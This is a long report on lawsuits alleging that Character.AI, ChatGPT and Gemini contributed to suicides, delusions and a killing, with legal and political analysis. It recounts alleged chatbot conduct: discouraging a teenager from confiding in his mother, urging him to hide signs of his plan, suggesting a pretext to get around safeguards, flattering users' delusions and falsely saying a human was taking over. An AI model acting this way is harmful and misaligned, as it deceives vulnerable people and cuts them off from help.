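Megan Garcia filed the first suit in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Garcia says he withdrew from his family, quit his school basketball team and kept finding ways back to the app when his parents took away his phone.

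She alleges that Character.AI designed its chatbots to seem like real people, offered them to children without adequate protection and did nothing effective when Sewell wrote about suicide. Her claims include product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders.

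Character.AI said it was heartbroken and that it had added a message directing users to a crisis line. It also said Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit, which the app allowed. That answers part of the complaint about sexual content but not the complaint about suicide. Google said it had played no part in designing or running the app.

The chat logs are harder to interpret than either side suggests. In one exchange, the character told Sewell not to talk about suicide and said she would not let him hurt himself. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came "home" to her right away, and she urged him to. Garcia takes this as encouragement to die. The words alone would fit an ordinary romantic role-play. But Sewell had already mentioned suicide to the character, and a safeguard that took those messages into account might have intervened.

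Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, before Sewell, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. She had confided for about three months in "Hero", a Character.AI chatbot based on a video game character. Her parents allege that Hero drew her away from family and friends, and that it did not direct her to help or alert anyone when she repeatedly said she was suicidal. Character.AI expressed sympathy and said it invested heavily in safety.

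By November 2025, the two organisations behind Garcia's suit, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, were representing six families against Character.AI. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others, so a jury is unlikely to hear the evidence in those cases.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. His parents' complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), describes how the conversations changed. By late autumn he was writing about his anxiety, the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and feeling that life was meaningless. He mentioned suicide in December. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, about 15 times the average OpenAI has since given for teenagers. He died by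 suicide on 11 April.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son Adam's closest confidant and then helped him plan his death. They say it gave him dangerous information, sometimes alongside crisis resources, and suggested a pretext he could use to keep it answering. Adam told ChatGPT about several attempts and wrote that nobody else knew. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he get help, but it did not end the conversations, and nobody at OpenAI intervened. After Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden.

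The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 for product liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

In November, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that his full chat history showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that he had asked people in his life for help but they had ignored him. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

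In its statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to release.

The two accounts overlap more than they appear to. The complaint describes ChatGPT suggesting that Adam seek help and then carrying on with the conversation, so the 100 referrals don't contradict it. It also quotes him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports what OpenAI says about his history. The two sides still dispute how much the referrals helped. They may have done little good if ChatGPT also advised him not to talk to his mother. However, the complaint doesn't show how common the harmful replies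 were among thousands of messages, which the full transcripts could.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three were brought by survivors.

| Person | Age | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Delusions, death by suicide |
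| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Delusions, death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Delusions, death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Delusions, death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

The harms are as the plaintiffs' lawyers summarised them in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The summaries are nearly identical, although the people's experiences were not. (The petition also gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place, probably by confusion with Madden.)

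Shamblin had recently graduated from Texas A&M University. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his distance from them. When he was avoiding contact on his mother's birthday, for example, it told him that he didn't owe anyone his presence. On the night he died, he talked to it for more than four hours before it gave him a crisis line. It also told him that a human was taking over the conversation, but when he asked whether that was possible, it said that it wasn't.

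Similarly, Enneking's mother says her son asked ChatGPT what would lead OpenAI to report a user to the police, and it replied that such reports were rare and usually required an imminent, specific plan. According to her complaint, he later described such a plan and nobody came. If the logs confirm this, he may have been hoping that someone would intervene.

Lacey turned to ChatGPT for help, according to the complaint described in Fortune (2025), but his father alleges that it made him addicted and depressed and eventually gave him dangerous information. Ceccanti, of Oregon, had used ChatGPT for a long time without apparent trouble. His wife says that in the spring of 2025 he came to believe it was conscious, and that he had a psychotic breakdown before he died that August.

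The survivors describe delusions that ChatGPT encouraged. Irwin believed he had made a discovery about faster-than-light travel. Brooks thought he had found a mathematical formula that could break the encryption used online. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his ideas were realistic, and it assured him they were. Madden says her conversations about spirituality led her to leave her job and go into debt.

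All seven plaintiffs claim product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. The four families also accuse OpenAI of breaking a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The cases are civil, and the families cite the criminal law to show that the company was negligent. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking", said it was reviewing the filings and pointed to its work with mental health clinicians. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

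### Delusions, a killing and the first suit over Gemini

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then died by suicide. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft that December. Edelson PC (2026), the firm representing the estate, describes the case as the first wrongful death suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The estate alleges that over several months ChatGPT strengthened Soelberg's paranoid delusions and agreed with him that his mother was a threat.

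Soelberg had posted videos of some of his conversations online, and the complaint relies heavily on them. The estate said OpenAI had refused to provide the complete logs. Without those, the videos may give a skewed picture, because a person with delusions may choose to post the replies that best support the delusions. OpenAI again expressed sympathy and said it would review the filing.

In March 2026 the same firm brought the first wrongful death suit over Google's Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, had started using it in August 2025 for everyday tasks such as shopping and trip planning, and died by suicide on 2 October. His father alleges that Gemini drew him into a delusional world in which it was his wife, and led him to attempt an attack near Miami International Airport. Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line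 many times. This could be true without disproving the allegation, as with OpenAI's defence in the Raine case. An illness that was already developing could also explain such a rapid decline, as in other cases of delusion.

### The suits of 2026

In January 2026 Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI over the death of her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. She alleges that ChatGPT became a close confidant, made death sound peaceful and rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, a childhood favourite, as a lullaby about suicide. In October 2025, about two weeks before Gordon died, Altman had said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT. OpenAI called Gordon's death very tragic and said it was reviewing the complaint.

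*Carrier v. OpenAI* concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old from Montreal. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that her mother had sued in a California state court. In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) described a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before the attempt.

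One recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the family's allegation that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophical mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence that he hadn't asked about. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. The family says ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone, and later helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

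Mathias's father, Charbel, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. The overlap is evidence that the conversations influenced his thinking, though the same words appear in many books about ancient philosophy.

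According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, Mathias had no history of mental illness and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is correct, OpenAI could not cite earlier risk factors as it has in the Raine case. But relatives and police can easily miss a teenager's distress. His father speaks of only "a few conversations" over three months, so this is not obviously a case of dependence. The family argues that these conversations changed what the 15-year-old believed about life.

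Tech Justice Law announced two other suits with this one in October 2026, both by survivors. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both say months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis.

### How many suits there are

The San Francisco Focal reported on 1 December 2026 that Mathias Habib's case was one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in California. Coordination means one judge handles similar cases from different courts. The coordination order of 3 February 2026 covered 12 suits: Raine, the seven from November, and four others, including those over Adams and Gordon. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it.

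Other evidence makes 33 plausible but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI said in February that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file a number of new cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted four new suits by Tech Justice Law and its partners in mid-October, on top of a dozen earlier ones. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported "dozens" of private suits against the company in total. An up-to-date list from the court would show whether 33 is correct.

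However many coordinated suits there are, not all of them concern a suicide. Only five of the first eight concerned a death. The group leaves out federal cases, such as those against Character.AI and Google, and the suits that several states have brought.

Some suits against OpenAI also involve safeguards but aren't evidence about whether chatbots contribute to suicide. *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* concerns an overdose, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a death that the parents blame on advice about medication. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to warn the police about the attacker. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the company disputes the families' account of its decisions.

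### What the complaints have in common, and what supports it

Five allegations recur in the suits against OpenAI, and several of them also appear in the suits against Character.AI and Google. The evidence for them varies in quality.

The plaintiffs in the first eight coordinated suits say OpenAI gave ChatGPT features that foster dependence: lasting memory, a human-like manner, flattery, replies that invite another message and constant availability. Chat logs can show these features at work. When Adam Raine wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything. The claim that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent remains an inference from its commercial interests, because the logs can't establish why it built the features.

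The allegation that ChatGPT validated users' despair has the most direct support, because the complaints quote its replies at length. When Adam wrote that life was meaningless, ChatGPT told him that this "makes sense in its own dark way". Acknowledging such a feeling isn't wrong in itself, so the replies that followed matter as much as the one quoted. The families also claim that this validation led to a death, but that is an inference the chat logs alone can't prove.

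**Discouraging disclosure.** The Raine and Shamblin complaints allege that ChatGPT gave specific advice to avoid particular relatives, which is hard to explain as misplaced sympathy. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT also told Adam Raine many times to contact people he trusted. The transcripts could contain both kinds of advice, and their timing may matter more than their number, since encouragement in December to call someone would not undo advice in late March to keep quiet.

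The Raines allege that OpenAI detected the danger to Adam but no human acted on it. They say its moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. Yet the software scored the last image he uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, according to the complaint. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so lawyers could have obtained similar scores after his death. OpenAI's internal records would show what its systems registered at the time and whether any employee saw it.

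Staff could not have read the conversations of more than a million possibly suicidal users a week, which partly explains why a human might not respond. But they could have given priority to a child with hundreds of flagged messages, and the complaint says ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age.

The Raines allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. They rely on press reports and public remarks by employees, one of whom said "We basically failed at the process". This is reasonable evidence of haste, but weaker evidence that haste caused Adam's death, because the team whose testing was squeezed assessed catastrophic risks, not conversations with suicidal teenagers, and because OpenAI had 11 months to correct the model before he died.

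The complaint has better evidence that the testing missed something. In August 2025 OpenAI published results in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that the company had originally tested the model almost entirely on single messages. As with later models, part of the gap may reflect a harder test.

According to the petition, all of the first eight suits concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. OpenAI released an update that month that it later withdrew for excessive flattery, but the update can't explain Adam's death, which came two weeks before the company finished releasing it. GPT-4o also can't explain what ChatGPT told Mathias Habib in his last weeks, because OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and he first asked about suicide in late March. His family will have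 to show that a newer model was defective too.

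## Can a chatbot maker be held liable for a suicide?

A court could hold a chatbot maker liable for a suicide, but no jury has yet decided such a case. The fullest ruling so far came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the suit. At that stage a judge hears no evidence and decides whether the complaint's allegations, if true, would support a legal claim.

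Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct targeted Sewell, not his mother. She made no finding that Character.AI had caused his death, and other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

### Product or service

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the company took reasonable care. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. Strict liability covers products, such as cars and water heaters, but generally not services, such as a haircut or legal advice.

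Product liability law doesn't usually cover ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers who had relied on it became gravely ill. The court held that the information in the book was not a product, although the physical book was. A chatbot supplies little except words, so the companies have a serious argument that product liability law doesn't apply to it.

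Garcia replied that an app also has a design, and Conway partly agreed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida ruling in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver.

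In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection goes too far for a missing age check, which is a defect whatever the characters say. It works better against claims about sycophancy, which users encounter only through the chatbot's words. The suits against OpenAI rely heavily on such claims, so they may be harder to fit into Conway's distinction than Garcia's was.

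OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in the California cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI can cite a 2023 California ruling that Facebook, as a platform connecting its users, was more like a service. But that court did not consider whether particular features, such as recommendation algorithms, might be products. That same year, a federal court in California examined social media features one by one and let some product claims proceed.

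If a court accepts OpenAI's description, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, which don't require a product, but they couldn't rely on strict liability. They would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which would take much more evidence of what its staff knew and decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the description would be "dispositive" if accepted, which overstates the stakes because the negligence claims would remain.

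### What makes a design defective

California courts use two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Few parents would expect a homework helper to discuss suicide with their child for months. However, California's Supreme Court has limited the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that a language model is too complicated for that.

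The second test compares a design's risks with its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

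The National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis of design defects, because no specific programming leads directly to a specific reply. In a conventional program, an engineer can often find the line of code that caused a fault. But in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that when a generative AI system chooses certain words over others, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it does so.

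But a plaintiff may not need to explain why a chatbot chose each word. Developers choose the training signals, the hidden instructions and the rules for ending a conversation, and they can test a model with and without each of them. Anthropic, for example, has compared Claude with and without its hidden instructions. An expert could run similar tests on an old version of ChatGPT and show how often a safeguard would have changed its replies.

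Those tests could show that a safeguard worked in 2026, but they wouldn't prove that it was feasible in April 2025, when Adam Raine died. OpenAI's internal records could help answer that by showing which safeguards its staff had already tried or proposed. Fewer dangerous replies on average also wouldn't prove that a particular person would have lived. And a safeguard that ends a conversation abruptly could harm someone else in crisis.

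Since January 2026, a company in California cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

A missing warning can be a defect too. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off Character.AI if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she hadn't shown she usually read warnings or monitored his use of technology. Conway ruled that she didn't have to show this in her complaint. Her habits could have mattered more at trial, because under Florida law a plaintiff who ignored a warning generally can't blame its contents for the injury.

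### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can usually sue the person who wrote the post but not Facebook. The law does not protect a company from liability for content it creates or develops, even in part.

Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that others provide, but chatbot makers have a weak claim to that protection because their own models write the replies. They could argue that a model only rearranges what other people have written, or that the user shaped the reply with a prompt. Character.AI would have a slightly better argument, since users write many of its characters. But a user who writes a character's description does not write what the character later says about suicide. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch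 suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated poetry and polemics, though his remark was not a ruling.

Conway's order does not settle the matter either, because the defendants relied mainly on free speech and on the argument that Character.AI was not a product. The Daily Journal's report on the case stated that Section 230 "does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases". That is a reasonable prediction, but the question is still open.

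The social media cases offer some support for holding chatbot makers liable. In November 2025 a California judge again rejected Section 230 as a defence and sent three suits over young users' mental health to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). If Section 230 doesn't protect the design of a service that mostly carries other users' posts, it is even less likely to protect a chatbot, which writes its own text.

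### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it also applies to private lawsuits because a court enforces the result. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what its characters said. Conway ruled that the company could assert this right for its users, much as courts have let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its customers.

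Conway then wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. This left open whether chatbots have free speech protection, though news reports sometimes treat it as a ruling that they have none. The defendants had compared the characters with video games and social media, which both receive protection, but Conway said they had not explained what made a chatbot similar. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 case that perhaps no human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

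Goldman calls the idea that chatbot output isn't speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", since speech consists of words strung together. The free speech group FIRE also objects, pointing out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit against the musician Ozzy Osbourne and his record company by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's songs.

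The critics are probably right that most chatbot output counts as speech. People use it to learn, argue and tell stories, and a government that could freely censor it would have great power over all three. But some speech has little or no protection. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that some states make it a crime to tell someone to die by suicide (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

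Even those laws have limits. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it, including with words. If other courts drew a similar line, a chatbot's agreement that life was meaningless might be protected, but its help in preparing a particular person to die might not. The 1988 case is also a weaker precedent than it first appears, because a songwriter addresses millions of strangers, while a chatbot replies to one person, who may already have described a plan.

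US federal courts generally allow appeals only at the end of a case, so Character.AI needed permission to appeal early. Conway refused in July 2025. The next ruling may come from a suit that doesn't concern suicide. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a dispute over the same defence in a Florida federal court, where a woman says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

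### Whether the chatbot caused the death

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free and deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so someone whose carelessness drove another person to despair was not liable for the death. Courts made exceptions if the defendant caused a mental state that left the person unable to resist the impulse to die, or had custody of the person, as a hospital or prison does. Some courts, including one in California in 1960, also allowed claims against defendants who deliberately caused severe distress.

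The first exception fits some chatbot cases better than others. If the lawyers for Joe Ceccanti's wife can prove that ChatGPT caused his psychotic breakdown, they can argue that he was no longer acting freely. Adam Raine described careful thought over several months in his chats, which a company could present as deliberate choice. His parents could reply that planning by a suicidal 16-year-old is a symptom of the crisis and doesn't show that he chose freely.

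A company can also argue that it had no duty to prevent the suicide. In 1988 California's Supreme Court ruled that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering informal help. OpenAI could argue that an assistant that never claimed to be a therapist should have no greater duty than those counsellors. However, the families allege that ChatGPT made the danger worse, not just that it failed to prevent a death.

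Conway's ruling relied on a similar distinction. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no authority for treating control over the app as custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it. Conway ruled that, on the facts alleged, Character.AI had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. This helps plaintiffs, but almost any popular product creates some foreseeable risk, so a later court might require more specific warning signs.

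OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users are suicidal in October 2025, so it can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen such users after that. For earlier deaths, families will have to show what the company knew at the time. OpenAI could answer that expecting suicidal users is different from expecting ChatGPT to harm them. In a case over the Florida State University shooting, it has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker if a user told ChatGPT about a plan and OpenAI's software flagged the messages, though a court would still have to decide whether an automated flag means the company knew.

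Even if a death was foreseeable, the family has to prove the chatbot was a substantial factor in it. Earlier suicidal thoughts help the company's case because they suggest the person might have died anyway, but they do not rule out liability, since someone who makes an existing condition worse can be responsible for the additional harm. In Adam Raine's case, a jury would have to weigh his history against his months of conversations with ChatGPT.

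### Terms of use and the user's own conduct

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from getting around safeguards. In contract law, this is a weak defence against a minor's family, because minors can usually cancel their agreements. Garcia cancelled any contract that Sewell had made with Character.AI. Conway cited the dispute over that contract when she let Garcia seek to recover the benefit the company gained from Sewell's subscription and data, but she did not decide whether the contract was valid.

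The terms have more force against adults, and warnings have helped OpenAI before. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) described a defamation suit in which OpenAI cited terms warning users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable". A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because of such warnings. But that case concerned a journalist who could check a false statement and didn't believe it. A general warning about errors is much less useful to someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide.

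A company can also argue that the user misused its product. Misuse is usually a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable, and companies know that distressed people confide in chatbots and that teenagers test limits. If the transcripts confirm the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT suggested a pretext for getting around its safeguards, OpenAI will find it harder to blame Adam for doing so.

More often, a user's conduct reduces the damages. California juries can divide responsibility by percentage, even under strict liability. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the person who died, the family would receive:

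$10 million × (1 − 0.30) = $7 million

A jury may be reluctant to assign much fault to a child or someone with delusions. It could also assign some of the fault to other people, which gives companies a reason to investigate how relatives and doctors responded.

### The settlements and the pending cases

Garcia's case ended before a jury could consider any of this. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, and it closed the case, according to a later order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026). Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and Garcia's means no appeals court will review Conway's ruling.

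Attention has therefore moved to California, where the coordinated suits against OpenAI are known as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Superior Court of California coordinated the first 12 in February 2026 and paused them, including OpenAI's challenges to the complaints, until a judge could take charge. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that coordination would prevent inconsistent rulings in an area with a "paucity of appellate authority".

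The cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. As of early December, there appears to be no ruling on whether the complaints are legally sufficient and no public trial date. KQED wrote on 1 December that the families were still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

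A separate suit, brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, is proceeding in federal court. The estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, had already sued in a California state court, and OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit because the two overlapped. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

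Seeborg agreed that the suits made the same kinds of claims, including design defect, failure to warn and wrongful death. But according to Courthouse News, he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. A jury could find that ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death without deciding whether it contributed to Soelberg's. Seeborg ruled on which courts could hear the dispute and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. As a result, a federal judge could rule on ChatGPT's design before the coordinated state cases reach that point.

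### The social media verdict as a model

The closest a jury has come to deciding this question was in March 2026, when jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. They awarded her a total of $6 million. Hers was the first of thousands of suits over social media and children's mental health to be tried as a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides judge what similar suits are worth.

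The verdict gives the chatbot plaintiffs a way around the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. In 2023 the judge in the social media cases had rejected the strict product liability claims but allowed claims for negligence. The woman's lawyers then focused on how the companies had designed their platforms and what they knew about the risks, not on particular posts. The families suing OpenAI could argue negligence in the same way, focusing on ChatGPT's memory, its sycophancy and the company's response to flagged messages, even if a court rules that ChatGPT is a service.

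The comparison is less helpful on causation. The woman could describe what had happened to her, and the jury did not have to decide what had caused a suicide. Her lawyers could also use years of internal research from Meta and YouTube, while most of the ChatGPT suits concern a model that was on the market for less than two years. However, OpenAI can't blame other users for what ChatGPT wrote.

A single verdict is also a weak guide to the next one. In August 2026 the lawyer for the next two plaintiffs asked the judge to combine their trials, but Meta's lawyer called them "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. In September the two sides disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, as Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported.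 Similar disputes are likely in the chatbot cases, because a company that blames a death on earlier problems will want the jury to hear about them.

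## How did these deaths become a political issue?

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, the *New York Times* told her son's story and a few state legislators took notice. Chatbots became a national political issue the following summer, when news of an internal Meta document, the Raine lawsuit and a Senate hearing all came within five weeks.

### Five weeks in 2025

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report on its AI* (Godoy, 2025) reports that Meta confirmed the document was genuine, but said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Two Republican senators called for an investigation the same day. One of them, Josh Hawley of Missouri, demanded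 that Meta preserve its records for Congress in the *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025). The rules concerned sexual content, not suicide, but they gave politicians a written policy that Meta admitted was its own, whereas the lawsuits had only allegations.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. California state senator Steve Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case, and on 11 September the legislature passed his bill on companion chatbots, SB 243. *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, from Padilla's office, noted that the Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into seven technology companies the same day.

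Five days later Hawley chaired what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the first major congressional hearing on chatbot safety. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), the official record, contains sworn testimony from three parents. Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, spoke about their sons' deaths. A Texas mother, speaking publicly for the first time, under the name Jane Doe, said her son had begun harming himself after months on Character.AI and now lived in a residential treatment centre.

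The parents were angry about both the chatbots and how the companies had treated them. Doe said Character.AI had forced her case into private arbitration, citing a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited the company's liability to $100. Garcia said the company had called Sewell's last messages trade secrets, so she had not been allowed to read them. These complaints help explain why the families wanted Congress to protect their right to sue in open court as well as require safety features.

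Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. That number is hard to interpret, because a simple count would include messages urging Adam to get help. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT five months later.

Nobody at the hearing spoke for the companies. Hawley said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to come or send a representative. FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence* reported that OpenAI had promised new safeguards for teenagers just before the hearing. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI told NPR they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer.

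Without the companies there, some broad claims went unchallenged. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called the deaths "the tip of the iceberg" and supported this with his organisation's finding that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, which doesn't measure harm. He gave more relevant evidence about Meta AI, saying that when testers posing as teenagers made obvious references to suicide, only about one in five conversations led to appropriate help.

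Bereaved families have continued to attend hearings and votes. Garcia testified several times in California for SB 243. On 30 April 2026, families watched the Senate Judiciary Committee vote 22–0 for Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reported that Hawley shared families' testimonials. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, voted for the bill but immediately asked for changes to the ban. Voting against the bill in front of the families would have been awkward, so the senators may have agreed less than the vote suggests.

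### The campaigners

The families' lawyers helped create the public debate. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law quoted chat logs in their complaints, which made private conversations available for reporters and legislators to use. Juliana Peralta's parents sued on the day of the Senate hearing, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted. Torney mentioned her in his testimony.

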